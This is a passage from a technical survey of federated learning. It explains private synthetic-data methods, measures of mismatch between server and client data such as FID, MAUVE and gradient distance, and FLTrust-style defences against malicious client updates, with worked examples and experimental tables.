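POPri and Private Evolution also share a limitation that federated learning avoids. In Hou and colleagues' example, the generator writes only English and the clients write only Spanish, so the clients have to score only irrelevant texts, and their scores may reinforce a model that is useless to them. The experiments on abstracts and speeches didn't test this, since Llama had probably seen a lot of similar writing. Private messages may be harder for it to imitate.

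### Apple's polling of phones

Apple described a similar system for email in 2025, in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*. Apple wanted realistic emails to improve features such as summaries, without collecting any real ones. It generates a large set of synthetic messages on many topics, including an invitation to play tennis the next day at 11:30. It then sends embeddings of these messages to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics.

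Each device compares the embeddings with those of a few recent emails and picks the closest. It then sends a noisy signal indicating which one it picked, without an IP address or an identifier that Apple could link to an account. Apple learns which messages devices choose most often. It can use those messages directly as training or test data, or create variations, for example by replacing tennis with football, and poll devices again.

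The devices add the noise by sometimes reporting a random answer instead of the true one. Apple therefore never receives a reliable vote from anyone, which is stronger protection than adding noise to a total. However, detecting a topic this way takes many more people. Suppose 10,000 devices choose among 100 messages, and each reports its true choice half the time and a random message otherwise. Every message gets about 50 random votes, give or take seven. If 20 devices really chose a message, it gets about 60 votes, and several messages that nobody chose will get as many by chance. If 500 devices chose it, it gets about 300 and stands out.

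In this simplified scheme, a device is 101 times as likely to report its true choice as any other particular message, so ε is about 4.6 for a single report. Apple's account doesn't include ε for the real system, so outsiders can't tell how strong the guarantee is. Apple says that hundreds of people must use a term in Genmoji, its feature for generating emoji from a description, before the term becomes discoverable. Apple uses the same systems to set the noise for emails.

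Emails on unusual topics will therefore be missing from the synthetic set. Apple said in 2025 that it used the synthetic data in beta releases and would soon use it to improve email summaries, but it published no measurements of the improvement.

### Averages that decode into images

Clients can describe their own data statistically instead of choosing among the server's candidates. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) do this for images in *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning*. Their method, FedKT-CSD, uses a public *autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short code and the other turns a code back into an image.

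Each client compresses its images into codes of 128 numbers and limits the length of each code. For each class it sends the number of images, the sum of their codes z, and the sum of the products zzᵀ, which records how the numbers in a code vary together. Secure aggregation adds up the clients' sums, and the server adds noise. With n images in a class, the server calculates

mean μ = (noisy sum of z) / n

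covariance = (noisy sum of zzᵀ) / n − μμᵀ

It corrects for errors caused by the noise, then draws new codes from a normal distribution with this mean and covariance and decodes them into any number of images.

The server gets the same mean and variance however the images are divided among clients. Suppose each code is a single number, one client has the codes 1 and 3, and another has the code 5. The clients send sums of 4 and 5, sums of squares of 10 and 25, and counts of 2 and 1. The server computes a mean of 9/3 = 3 and a variance of 35/3 − 9 = 2.67, the same as if it had all three codes. In tests on satellite images, a model trained on the synthetic images was 81.0 percent accurate when clients had different mixtures of classes and 80.5 percent accurate when each had only two of the ten classes.

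These results are for ε = 10, which is a weak privacy guarantee. On a set of everyday photographs in ten classes, accuracy was about 65 percent without noise, 62 percent at ε = 10 and 25 percent at ε = 1. The noise in a class's mean is also inversely proportional to its number of images. A class with 50 images gets 20 times as much noise as one with 1,000, so rare classes are again affected most.

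Some detail would be lost even without noise, because the method describes each class only by an average and the spread around it. If a class contains both close-ups and aerial views, many of the decoded images will be blends of the two. Hoefler and colleagues concede that their synthetic satellite images are not fully realistic, but the classes remain distinct enough to train a classifier.

The guarantee covers the content of one image but not its class, which in a hospital might be the diagnosis. Hoefler and colleagues treat class labels as public and outline an extension to protect them. The server adds the noise after it receives the exact totals, so the guarantee protects against people who see the synthetic images but not against the server.

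Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use similar summaries, with no formal guarantee, in *Scaling Synthetic-Image Pre-Training for Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Vision Models*. In their method, FeDiSyn, each device groups the codes of its images within each class, adds noise to the group averages and uploads them. An image generator then combines these averages with text descriptions to produce images that match the devices' own in visual style as well as subject. Pre-training on these generated images helped cut total training time by more than half.

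Ma and colleagues argue that this causes "minimal privacy leakage" because devices upload little information and the generated images differ in content from the originals. But an average over very few images can be revealing, and if a device has only one image in a class, the average is that image's code. The added noise makes the code harder to decode, but they don't scale it to how much one image could change the average, so it doesn't give a differential privacy guarantee with a known ε.

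### Condensed examples

Clients can also send artificial examples made to have the same effect on training as their real data. In *FedLAP-DP* (Wang, Kerkouche and colleagues, 2023), each client makes a small set of artificial images every round. The client computes the current model's gradient on a batch of real images, limiting the size of each image's contribution and adding noise. It then adjusts the pixels of the artificial images until they produce nearly the same gradient. It repeats this at several points along a short stretch of training, because a match at one point might not hold once the model changes.

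The server trains the global model on all the clients' artificial images. It stops when the parameters have moved a set distance from their starting point, because the images don't reliably stand in for the clients' data beyond that. The clients then make new images for the new model. These images suit training but not the other uses of a stand-in dataset. Engineers can't learn anything by looking at them because they resemble random noise, and would learn little about other models by testing on them.

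In the experiments, each of the five clients had data from two of the ten classes. The table compares the method's accuracy with that of federated averaging under the same privacy guarantee.

| Privacy | Handwritten digits: FedLAP | Handwritten digits: FedAvg | CIFAR-10: FedLAP | CIFAR-10: FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 2.79 | 60.7% | 45.3% | 21.4% | 17.1% |
| ε = 10.18 | 87.8% | 87.0% | 36.1% | 31.2% |
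| No guarantee | 98.1% | 96.6% | 71.9% | 75.2% |

Condensed examples generally worked better than ordinary updates under strict privacy, but both methods were far less accurate on CIFAR-10 with a privacy guarantee than without one. Noise may explain only part of FedLAP's drop, because its clients also sent fewer images per class in the private runs (10 instead of 50).

Condensing itself also loses information. When every client had all ten CIFAR-10 classes, FedLAP's accuracy without noise fell to 62.5 percent, compared with 73.5 percent for federated averaging. Wang and colleagues note that accuracy may fall as clients hold more classes if the number of optimisation steps stays the same. Clients also took about five times as long to make the images as to complete an ordinary round.

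### Generators trained on the clients' models

A server can train a generator without any examples or reports from clients if it has the models they trained. In the basic version, the generator G turns random numbers z and a class y into an image. The server passes the image to the K client models f₁ to f_K and adjusts the generator to minimise

loss((1/K) Σₖ fₖ(G(z, y)), y)

The server looks for images that the clients' models, on average, assign to the intended class. It can then use these images to combine the models by distillation. According to Hoefler and colleagues, FedGen (2021) and FedFTG (2022) use the outputs of client models to train generators or refine the global model. DENSE (2022) and Co-Boosting (2024) combine the clients' models after a single round of communication.

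Clients send nothing beyond what ordinary federated learning requires, but the generator can recover only what the models have retained. A classifier that tells ships from birds by the background can work without details of either, so it may label generated pictures of sea and sky as ships and birds. Hein and colleagues showed that networks are also often confident about images unlike anything in their training data, so a generator may produce meaningless patterns that the models classify with high confidence.

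This gets worse when clients have very different data, because no single model has been trained on all the classes. In Hoefler and colleagues' tests, DENSE's accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.4 to 40.3 percent when each client had only two classes. On CIFAR-100, where each client had ten of the hundred classes, its accuracy was 3.8 percent.

DENSE and Co-Boosting have no formal privacy guarantee. Their developers tested privacy with *membership inference*, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Such a test can show that a known attack fails, but it can't rule out a better one. If clients trained their models with differential privacy, the guarantee would also cover the generator and its images, but the noise would further weaken models that each learned from one client's limited data.

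### What the stand-in can reveal

Synthetic data can reveal real records, because a generator that has learned from them may reproduce some almost word for word. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) call the belief that synthetic data is inherently private a "common and dangerous misconception". This is a particular problem for generators trained on client models, because an attacker would use much the same procedure to reconstruct the clients' images. The attack becomes more successful as the generator gets better at imitating those images.

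Training can leak information even when the images don't look real. FedLAP's images look like noise, but membership inference attacks succeeded against models trained with the version that lacks a formal guarantee. Against models trained with the guarantee, the attacks did no better than guessing.

The methods with a guarantee also differ in what they protect:

| Method | What the device sends | What the formal guarantee protects | ε in the tests |
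|---|---|---|---|
| Private Evolution, federated | Votes for candidates | Everything from one user | 1 and 7 |
| POPri | Similarity scores | Everything from one user | 1 and 7 |
| Apple's polling | A noisy choice of message | Individual choices, to an unknown degree | Not published |
| FedKT-CSD | Sums of image codes, class counts | One image, but not its class | Mostly 10 |
| FedLAP-DP | Condensed images | One record | 2.79 and 10.18 |
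| FeDiSyn | Noisy averages of image codes, class counts | Nothing | None |
| DENSE, Co-Boosting | Trained models | Nothing | None |

FedKT-CSD and FedLAP-DP protect single records, so they are better suited to hospitals, where each patient may have only one, than to phones.

In both of these methods, clients send a detailed description of their data, and accuracy rises steeply as ε grows. Votes and scores convey much less information, so POPri and Private Evolution can work under strict privacy, but their accuracy levels off well below what real data would give.

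Another advantage of votes is that they can't introduce a phrase that the generator didn't write. But a curious server could add candidates based on what it suspects a particular person has written, and watch how many votes they get. Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) tested this attack in *Canaries in the Bank*. They replaced 64 of 8,192 candidates with texts aimed at one known user and tried to tell from the noisy vote totals whether that user had taken part.

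The formal guarantee for a round was ε = 1.695, which means that including the user could change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 5.4. Aketi and colleagues used their attacks' success rate to calculate the smallest ε consistent with the leakage they observed. Their best attack gave 0.56 for real Yelp reviews and 0.68 for real tweets, a factor of about two at most. It gave about 1.1, a factor of three, when the user's records were random strings of characters. Almost nobody else has records similar to such strings, so the added candidates collect that user's votes and few others. People who write in a rare language or about an unusual subject may be easier to detect for the same reason, even though their messages are the least likely to survive the vote.

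## How can the server measure the mismatch?

Measuring the distance between two datasets requires information from both, and the server has only one of them. An engineer can easily compare Wikipedia with Reddit, but comparing either with people's private messages requires information from their phones. The phones can either send protected summaries of the messages, which the server uses to calculate a distance, or test a model on the messages and return its score.

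Researchers often skip the measurement even in simulations, where both datasets are on one computer. *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Freire, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies that used stand-in data for distillation. Only 26 reported a number for the quality of that data. In 43, the researchers claimed that better stand-in data led to a better model, but only 14 backed this up with experiments. None established how much accuracy rises when a similarity score improves by a given amount.

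### FID and MAUVE

The usual similarity score for images is the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID). An image-recognition network converts each image into a list of features, typically 2,048 numbers. The engineer computes the mean μ of each dataset's features and their covariance Σ, which records how the features vary together. Then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Means of 3 and 5 with standard deviations of 1 and 2 give 4 + 1 = 5. A perfect match gives 0.

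Blur, unusual colours and unfamiliar subjects all raise FID because they shift the features. Differences that leave the mean and covariance unchanged don't affect it. For example, the FID is 0 if a feature is −1 for half the images in one dataset and +1 for the rest, while its values in the other dataset form a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. FID also doesn't use labels.

*FedLBW* (Kundroo, Singh and Kim, 2026) compared FID with the accuracy of the trained model. In this method, the server gives more weight to client models that have a lower loss on about 1,000 images it holds. The researchers trained on CIFAR-10 with six versions of the server's images. They also measured how closely each version's ranking of the client models matched the balanced version's ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

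| Server's images | FID | Agreement on ranking | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, balanced classes | 51.1 | 1.00 | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-10, slightly uneven classes | 52.7 | 0.97 | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-10, more uneven classes | 53.8 | 0.98 | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-10, very uneven classes | 57.1 | 0.98 | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered brightness | 55.3 | 0.81 | 71.6% |
| House numbers | 138.4 | 0.42 | 70.0% |

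The balanced images come from the same source as the clients' images, yet their FID is 51. This is probably because 1,000 images are too few to estimate the covariance of so many features, which raises the FID. An FID is therefore hard to interpret without the FID of a real sample of the same size to compare it with.

FID values between 51 and 57 did not predict accuracy. The accuracies in that range differ by less than one percentage point, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.4 points across repeated runs with the balanced images. Altering the brightness raised FID less than making the classes very uneven did, but it changed the ranking of the clients far more. Only the house numbers stand out in every column, and they are an obvious mismatch for photographs of animals and vehicles even without FID.

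For text, a widely used score is *MAUVE*. Ponomareva and colleagues describe it in their guide to private synthetic data:

1. A language model converts every text in both datasets into an embedding.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts all the embeddings together into k groups.
3. The engineer counts what share of each dataset falls into each group. This gives two histograms, P for the real texts and Q for the stand-in texts.
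4. The engineer compares P and Q with mixtures of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for values of λ between 0 and 1. Each mixture gives a point with the coordinates exp(−c KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c KL(P‖R)). KL is a standard measure of how far one histogram is from another, and c is a constant, usually 5.
5. MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points. Its maximum is 1.

The first coordinate falls when the stand-in contains texts that real users rarely write, and the second falls when it lacks texts they do write. The mixtures are necessary because KL becomes infinite if a group is empty in one dataset but not in the other.

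Two samples of real text can also score below 1 on MAUVE. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore advise comparing real text with real text first, using the same sample size, and repeating the calculation on several random samples. The score also depends on the embeddings. If they capture topics but not spelling, a correctly spelt message and a misspelt one about the same dinner end up in the same group, and MAUVE can't show that a keyboard's stand-in text lacks typing mistakes.

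### A classifier that tells the datasets apart

Instead of choosing features to compare, an engineer can train a classifier to guess which dataset an example came from. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, introduced a distance of this kind. The engineer mixes equal numbers of examples from both datasets, trains the classifier on some of them and measures its error e on the rest. The *proxy distance* is

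2(1 − 2e)

At e = 0.5, the classifier does no better than chance and the distance is 0. At e = 0.1, the distance is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. A perfect classifier gives the maximum of 2. The factor 1 − 2e is the share of stand-in examples that the classifier labels "stand-in" minus the share of private examples that it labels "stand-in".

This method can find any pattern the classifier can learn, including many that FID misses. Some of those patterns don't matter. If the public photographs went through a different compression program, the classifier may separate the datasets almost perfectly, even though a model trained on one would work well on the other. The method can also miss differences that do matter, since a distance near 0 may only mean that the classifier was too simple. In federated learning, the server could send stand-in examples to the clients, which would train the classifier together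 on those examples and their own.

### Comparing gradients

Two datasets can look different and still teach a model similar things. Gu, Kamath and Wu (2023), in *Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance*, therefore compare the directions in which two datasets push a model's parameters. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a batch of examples from each dataset and give them random labels.
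2. Compute the gradient of the model's loss on each example. With m examples and p parameters, each dataset gives an m × p matrix.
3. Use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the k directions that account for most of each matrix.
4. Measure the angles θ₁ to θₖ between the two sets of directions and compute d = √(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θₖ).

With two directions and angles of 10 and 30 degrees, d = √(0.03 + 0.25) = 0.53. If the two sets of directions span the same space, d = 0.

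Gu and colleagues tested whether this distance predicts which public dataset helps private training most. The table shows results from two of their tests on medical images. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 50 percent. In the X-ray test, the training method used the public data's gradient directions to reduce the privacy noise. In the skin test, the model had extra pre-training on the public data.

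| Private data | Public data | Distance | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Same collection | 0.15 | 69.0% |
| Chest X-rays | Another X-ray collection | 0.36 | 66.6% |
| Chest X-rays | None | – | 64.9% |
| Chest X-rays | CIFAR-100 | 0.55 | 48.8% |
| Skin lesions | Same collection | 0.50 | 87.1% |
| Skin lesions | Another skin collection | 0.68 | 85.5% |
| Skin lesions | None | – | 85.4% |
| Skin lesions | CIFAR-100 | 0.73 | 84.9% |
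| Skin lesions | Chest X-rays | 0.73 | 84.9% |

The closer dataset gave the better result in all six main comparisons, apart from the tie in the last two rows. Many of these choices were easy, since anyone would pick X-rays over CIFAR-100 for an X-ray task. But the method was also right in a surprising case: for a CIFAR-10 task, it rated CIFAR-100 as slightly closer than held-out CIFAR-10 images, and CIFAR-100 did give an accuracy one point higher. Task2Vec, an earlier method, put CIFAR-100 and the second X-ray collection at the same distance from the private X-rays, although CIFAR-100 ruined the model and the second X-ray collection improved it.

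The distance ranks datasets but doesn't show whether the best one is good enough, because no single cut-off works for all tasks. CIFAR-100 at 0.55 did great damage in the X-ray test. MNIST digits at 0.50 raised accuracy on a clothing task from 79.8 to 83.9 percent with the same training method, and the second skin collection at 0.68 did no harm.

To save computation, Gu and colleagues also measured distances with a small network of about 30,000 parameters and used those distances to predict results for larger networks. The rankings mostly held. One exception was a large vision transformer trained on the skin images. The distance measured with the small network was shorter for CIFAR-100 than for chest X-rays (0.67 against 0.76), but the transformer did better with the X-rays (78.7 percent against 77.1).

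Computing the distance requires a batch of private examples. Gu and colleagues used one without privacy protection in their tests, arguing that a single batch leaks little. They also propose a differentially private version. Their accuracy guarantee for that version covers only k = 1 and requires the number of private examples to grow in proportion to the number of parameters. In federated learning, no single party holds such a batch. The clients could add up the products of their gradients instead, but even for the small network, each client would have to send about 450 million numbers.

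### What a distance implies about errors

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a model can do on one dataset than on another. For a model trained on stand-in data, it is

error on clients' data ≤ error on stand-in data + ½d + β

Here β is the lowest combined error that a single model can achieve on the two datasets. The divergence d depends on how often two models of the chosen type disagree with each other. Each pair has one disagreement rate on the stand-in data and another on the clients' data, and d is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair.

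The proof compares the trained model, h, with the best joint model, h*. On the clients' data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there is at most ½d higher than on the stand-in data, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The error of h on the clients' data is therefore at most its error on the stand-in data plus ½d plus β, where β is the sum of h*'s errors on the two datasets.

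Suppose a model is wrong on 5 percent of the stand-in data, d is 0.20 and β is 0.03. Its error on the clients' data is then at most

0.05 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.18

The true error could be 18 percent or 4 percent. A second stand-in dataset with a limit of 25 percent might still produce the better model. With a divergence of 1.6, the limit would be 88 percent, which is worse than flipping a coin on a two-class task. Large networks make this problem worse because a flexible class of models includes many pairs that disagree on one dataset and agree on the other.

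The server can estimate d from unlabelled examples, but not β. If the clients and the server have the same images of handwritten digits but label 20 percent of them differently, d is 0. A model that reproduces the server's labels then has no errors on the stand-in data but is wrong on 20 percent of the clients' data, and β accounts for the whole error. The server can't distinguish this case from a perfect match using images alone, so FID, the classifier and gradient subspace distance with its random labels can't detect the mismatch.

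*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating this term usually requires some labelled examples from the target, which here means the clients. The alternative is to assume that equal inputs have equal labels, but that is one of the things the engineer wanted to check. If the clients do have labels, they can measure the model's error directly, without a bound.

Making the two datasets look more alike doesn't necessarily help. Some methods lower d by training a network to produce features that hide which dataset an example came from. But *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a case in which such features had a much higher β than those of an ordinary pre-trained network.

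### Measuring on the clients' devices

Clients can help the server compute a distance. For FID, each client sends only the sums of its features and of their products, but with 2,048 features that is about 2.1 million numbers. MAUVE needs fewer, because the server can fix groups of texts in advance and each client then counts how many of its texts fall into each group. However, a private text on a topic that the groups don't cover is counted in the nearest group, so the counts won't show that the topic is missing.

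The noise that protects such summaries also makes the measured distance less accurate. *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* (2026) compares distances between clients' noisy summaries with distances between the data themselves, for 44,850 pairings of clients and training rounds. The average error was 0.32 relative to the Jensen–Shannon distance, which can't exceed 1. With errors this large, the server could probably detect a large mismatch but not a moderate one.

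The server can use *federated evaluation* instead of a distance. It trains a model on the stand-in data, clients score the model on their own data, and the server compares that score with the model's score on held-back stand-in examples. If the model gets 90 percent right on the server and 80 percent on the clients, the stand-in data overstates its accuracy by ten percentage points. The Gboard developers' comparison of logs with phones was a check of this kind. It works for keyboards because the next word a user types serves as the label, but most people's photographs have no labels.

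A model can score the same on the server and the clients even when their data differ, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Testing several models is more informative because it shows whether the stand-in data ranks them correctly. Google's engineers used ten models for this reason when they reweighted their proofreading test sentences to fit A/B results. Ponomareva and colleagues call live A/B tests the most definitive evaluation and treat federated evaluation as a useful step before them. They also recommend reading samples of synthetic data, which causes no privacy loss and can expose obvious faults.

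Clients should return counts rather than scores, because averaging scores can mislead. Suppose one client's model flags one email as spam, correctly, while another's flags 99, of which ten are spam. The average precision is 55 percent, but only 11 of the 100 flagged emails are spam. *FLAM* (2026) breaks scores down into such counts and gets the same results as a central evaluation. When the balance between missed cases and false alarms matters, *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (2025) describes how to reconstruct the full trade-off from noisy histograms.

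Even a score needs protection, because knowing whether a prediction was right can reveal the private label (Cormode, 2022, *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers*). If a model predicts that a patient has a disease and the hospital reports that the prediction was correct, the hospital has revealed the diagnosis.

Each protected test uses up some of the privacy budget. The simplest rule is to add up the ε values of all tests, so 20 tests at ε = 0.1 use at most ε = 2. The noise on the average accuracy in a single test is typically 1 / (ε × S) for S clients, by Kuo and colleagues' formula. At ε = 0.1, that is 0.1 percentage points with 10,000 phones and 10 points with 100 hospitals. Hospitals would rarely have enough privacy budget to compare several stand-in datasets this way.

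Dividing the clients among the candidates would save budget but leave fewer clients to test each one. Liebenow and colleagues tried this when choosing training settings and found that the scores varied too much to identify the best settings reliably, even without privacy noise. This would be less of a problem for a company with millions of phones.

The tests are also slow. Each one takes at least a day to reach phones in every time zone, and each change to the stand-in data means training and sending out another model. Computing a distance on the server takes minutes, so engineers will probably do that for daily work and test on devices only occasionally.

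### A good score with a group missing

Small groups have little influence on any of these scores. For the very uneven dataset in Kundroo and colleagues' table, FID rose only from 51 to 57, even though the setting they used to draw its class proportions typically gives about six of the ten classes less than 1 percent of the images each.

A calculation shows the same for text. Suppose 2 percent of a keyboard's users mix two languages and write 2 percent of the messages. The stand-in dataset lacks these messages but matches all the others perfectly. If the mixed messages form groups of their own, MAUVE with c = 5 is 0.995, close to its maximum of 1. The best possible classifier identifies the mixed messages but does no better than chance on the rest, so its error is 0.49 and the proxy distance is 0.04, close to the ideal value of 0.

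A model trained on this dataset might predict 15 percent of next words correctly for most users but only 5 percent for those who mix languages. The average on phones would be 14.8 percent, so federated evaluation would give almost the same result as the 15 percent on stand-in data.

The failure shows up only if the engineer thinks of the group beforehand and asks for its score separately. Ponomareva and colleagues list measures for comparing groups, including one that adds up the differences between each group's false-alarm rate and the overall rate. If every phone belongs to exactly one group, separate totals use no more privacy budget than a single total, but each total gets the full amount of noise. In a test of 10,000 phones at ε = 0.1, the score for the 200 phones in the small group would have noise of about 5 percentage points, half the gap the engineer is looking for. With 100,000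 phones, the noise would be about 0.5 points and the gap would be clear.

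## What goes wrong when client updates are judged against a mismatched dataset?

A server can check a client's update by comparing it with one computed from data the server trusts. If the trusted data differ too much from the clients' data, the server can favour attackers' updates over those of honest clients, and training can fail even without an attack.

### How FLTrust scores an update

Most methods of this kind build on FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2020. A root dataset of 100 examples was enough in their tests. A round goes like this:

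1. The clients train the global model on their own data and return their updates g₁ to gₙ.
2. The server trains the same model on the root data in the same way, which gives its own update g₀.
3. The server gives each client a *trust score*, the cosine similarity between the client's update and its own, with negative values set to zero:

   TSᵢ = max(0, gᵢ · g₀ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g₀‖))

4. It rescales each client's update to the length of its own:

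   ḡᵢ = (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ

5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust, and adds the result to the global model, multiplied by a step size α:

   g = Σᵢ TSᵢ ḡᵢ / Σᵢ TSᵢ

   w ← w + αg

The zero floor excludes updates that point away from the server's update. Rescaling stops an attacker from dominating the average with a huge update. It also enlarges small updates, which Cao and colleagues consider more likely to be honest. Unlike federated averaging, the rule does not weight clients by how many examples they have.

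Cao and colleagues tested these steps on MNIST-0.5, a set of handwritten digits divided so that about half of each client's images show the same digit. One client in five was malicious. Without the zero floor, the error rate was 28 percent with no attack and at least 90 percent under attack. Without rescaling, an attack that enlarged the malicious updates raised the error rate to 94 percent. The full method kept the error rate at 5 or 6 percent under every attack tested, including an *adaptive attack*, in which the attacker knows every update, including the server's, and searches for the malicious updates that push the model furthest from the direction it would otherwise take.

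### A harmful update can earn more trust

Suppose a model has only two parameters. The server's update is (1, 0), an honest client's is (0.6, 0.8) and a harmful client's is (0.9, −0.436). All three have a length of 1, so rescaling changes nothing. The honest client's trust score is 0.6 and the harmful client's is 0.9. The average is

[0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.9 × (0.9, −0.436)] / 1.5 = (0.78, 0.06)

The first parameter could stand for what the model learns from the root data, and the second for something found only in the clients' data, such as slang. Training on the honest client's data would change the second parameter by 0.8, but the combined update keeps almost none of that change. A plain average would have been (0.75, 0.18), which keeps three times as much of it.

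The attacker could have more influence by changing the angle of its update. An update at an angle θ to the server's has a sideways part of sin θ and a trust score of cos θ, so its sideways influence is proportional to sin θ × cos θ, which is greatest at 45 degrees. If the attacker sends (0.707, −0.707), its trust score falls to 0.71, but the average change in the second parameter becomes −0.02.

Real models have thousands or millions of parameters, and the server's update gives only one direction to compare client updates with. A malicious client can earn trust by training properly on the main task while planting a backdoor in parameters that the root data hardly affect. This may be why FLTrust barely slowed several of the backdoors in TrojanDam's tests.

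The server also divides each trust score by the total, so only the ratios between scores matter. Scores of 0.02 and 0.01 give the same weights as 0.8 and 0.4. If the root data match the clients' data so badly that every score is close to zero, the model still moves just as far, even though the differences between the scores may be mostly due to chance.

The same division leaves the server unprotected if all the clients are malicious. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) tested FLTrust on a model that recognises simple sketches, using 1,000 root examples kept from earlier training on the server. FLTrust cut a backdoor's success rate from 31.3 to 4.0 percent when half the clients were malicious, but gave no protection when all of them were.

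The mismatch in that test was mild, because the clients' sketches and the root examples came from the same drawing game. The clients had sketches that were difficult for the model, while the root examples were selected at random. Perifanis and Pavlidis found that the defence caused no measurable loss of accuracy. But their global test set also consisted of ordinary sketches, so it would hardly have shown a loss on the clients' difficult ones.

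### Earlier filters

Servers had used their own data to screen updates before FLTrust. Zeno (2019) and Zeno++ (2020), both by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, score each update and reject those with low scores. Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, use a version of the Zeno++ score. For an update Δ, it is

score = −Δ · ∇f₀ − ρ‖Δ‖²

where f₀ is the model's loss on the server's data and ∇f₀ is its gradient. The first term estimates how much the update would reduce that loss, and the second penalises long updates. If (1, 0) is the direction that reduces the loss and ρ is 0.1, the honest client in the example above scores 0.5 and the harmful one 0.8. The filter would therefore make the same mistake as FLTrust.

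Mai and colleagues tested a filter much like Zeno++ on CIFAR-10. The server's photographs came from a different collection, and 30 percent of clients were malicious. When the server averaged the updates that passed the filter, the model was 11 to 12 percent accurate, barely better than guessing. Without the filter, the model reached 66 percent accuracy when the server replaced the average with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

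Another early method removes updates that appear harmful on a validation set. Three of FLTrust's four developers had worked on it, and they report that it is ineffective in many cases.

### How much class bias FLTrust tolerates

To test the effect of mismatch, Cao and colleagues made one class more common in the root dataset and divided the rest evenly among the other classes. One measure of this mismatch is *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class proportions. If the clients' data has ten equally common classes, the distance is the favoured class's share of the root dataset minus 0.1. The table shows the model's error rate.

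| Share of one class | Distance | MNIST-0.5, no attack | MNIST-0.5, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 5% | 7% | 18% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The model fails abruptly as the mismatch grows. On MNIST-0.5 under attack, the first 0.5 of distance adds 7 percentage points to the error, and the next 0.2 adds 77. On CIFAR-10, a share of 0.8 ruins the model even without an attacker. An engineer who tried only slightly biased root datasets would see no sign that a collapse was near. Measuring FID would help little, since it hardly changed in the FedLBW experiment when the classes became very uneven.

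The tipping point also depends on the task. At a share of 0.6, the adaptive attack raised the error to 90 percent on photographs of clothing, but only to 9 percent on movement data from 30 phone users. So no single limit on the distance would suit every task, though a share of 0.4 did little harm on most of the six datasets.

Two features of the method probably contribute to the collapse. First, when one class dominates the root dataset, the method gives high trust to updates that make the model predict that class more often. Second, the combined update can't be longer than the server's own. Once the model gets the dominant class right, the server's update shrinks and the clients' updates shrink with it, so training may stall before the model learns the other classes.

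However, the experiment changes both the class proportions and the number of examples in each class. With 100 root examples and a share of 0.8 for one class, only about two examples remain for each of the other classes, so a larger root dataset with the same proportions might work much better. The experiment also tests only differences in class proportions. Root images that look different from the clients' images, or have different correct labels, could cause problems even when the class proportions match.

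### A guarantee that rests on the root data

Cao and colleagues proved that FLTrust's model ends up within a certain distance of the best possible model w*. With high probability, after t rounds,

‖wᵗ − w*‖ ≤ (1 − q)ᵗ ‖w⁰ − w*‖ + 12αΔ₁ / q

Δ₁ = σ₁ √(2 / |D₀|) √(d log 6 + log(3/δ))

Here |D₀| is the number of root examples, d is the number of parameters, σ₁ describes how much the gradients vary, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Under suitable conditions q lies between 0 and 1, so the first term shrinks every round while the second remains. Quadrupling the number of root examples halves Δ₁.

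The theorem assumes that the server and all the clients share one distribution, so it doesn't cover the biased root datasets in the table. It also assumes a loss with a single, bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks don't have. The bound is also loose. For the smallest model tested (about 3,400 parameters), 100 root examples give a Δ₁ of 11σ₁, which the formula multiplies by 12α/q.

The bound holds even if every client is malicious. This is possible only because the bound relies entirely on the root data, so it can't show that honest clients improve the model. If the root data came from another distribution, the argument would at best show that training moves towards the model that suits those data.

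In practice, the clients contribute most of what the model learns. On MNIST-0.5, training on the root data alone gave a 21 percent error rate, compared with 5 percent for FLTrust. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a larger difference for a related defence, with 60 percent of clients malicious. Training on 100 trusted images alone gave at most 28.7 percent accuracy, while federated training that used the same images as a safeguard reached 89.4 percent. With 1,500 images, the figures were 60.9 and 91.3 percent.

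A dataset can be far too small to train a good model and still help identify bad updates. The check needs only a direction that is roughly correct for all the honest clients, including those with unusual data.

### Separate root data for each group

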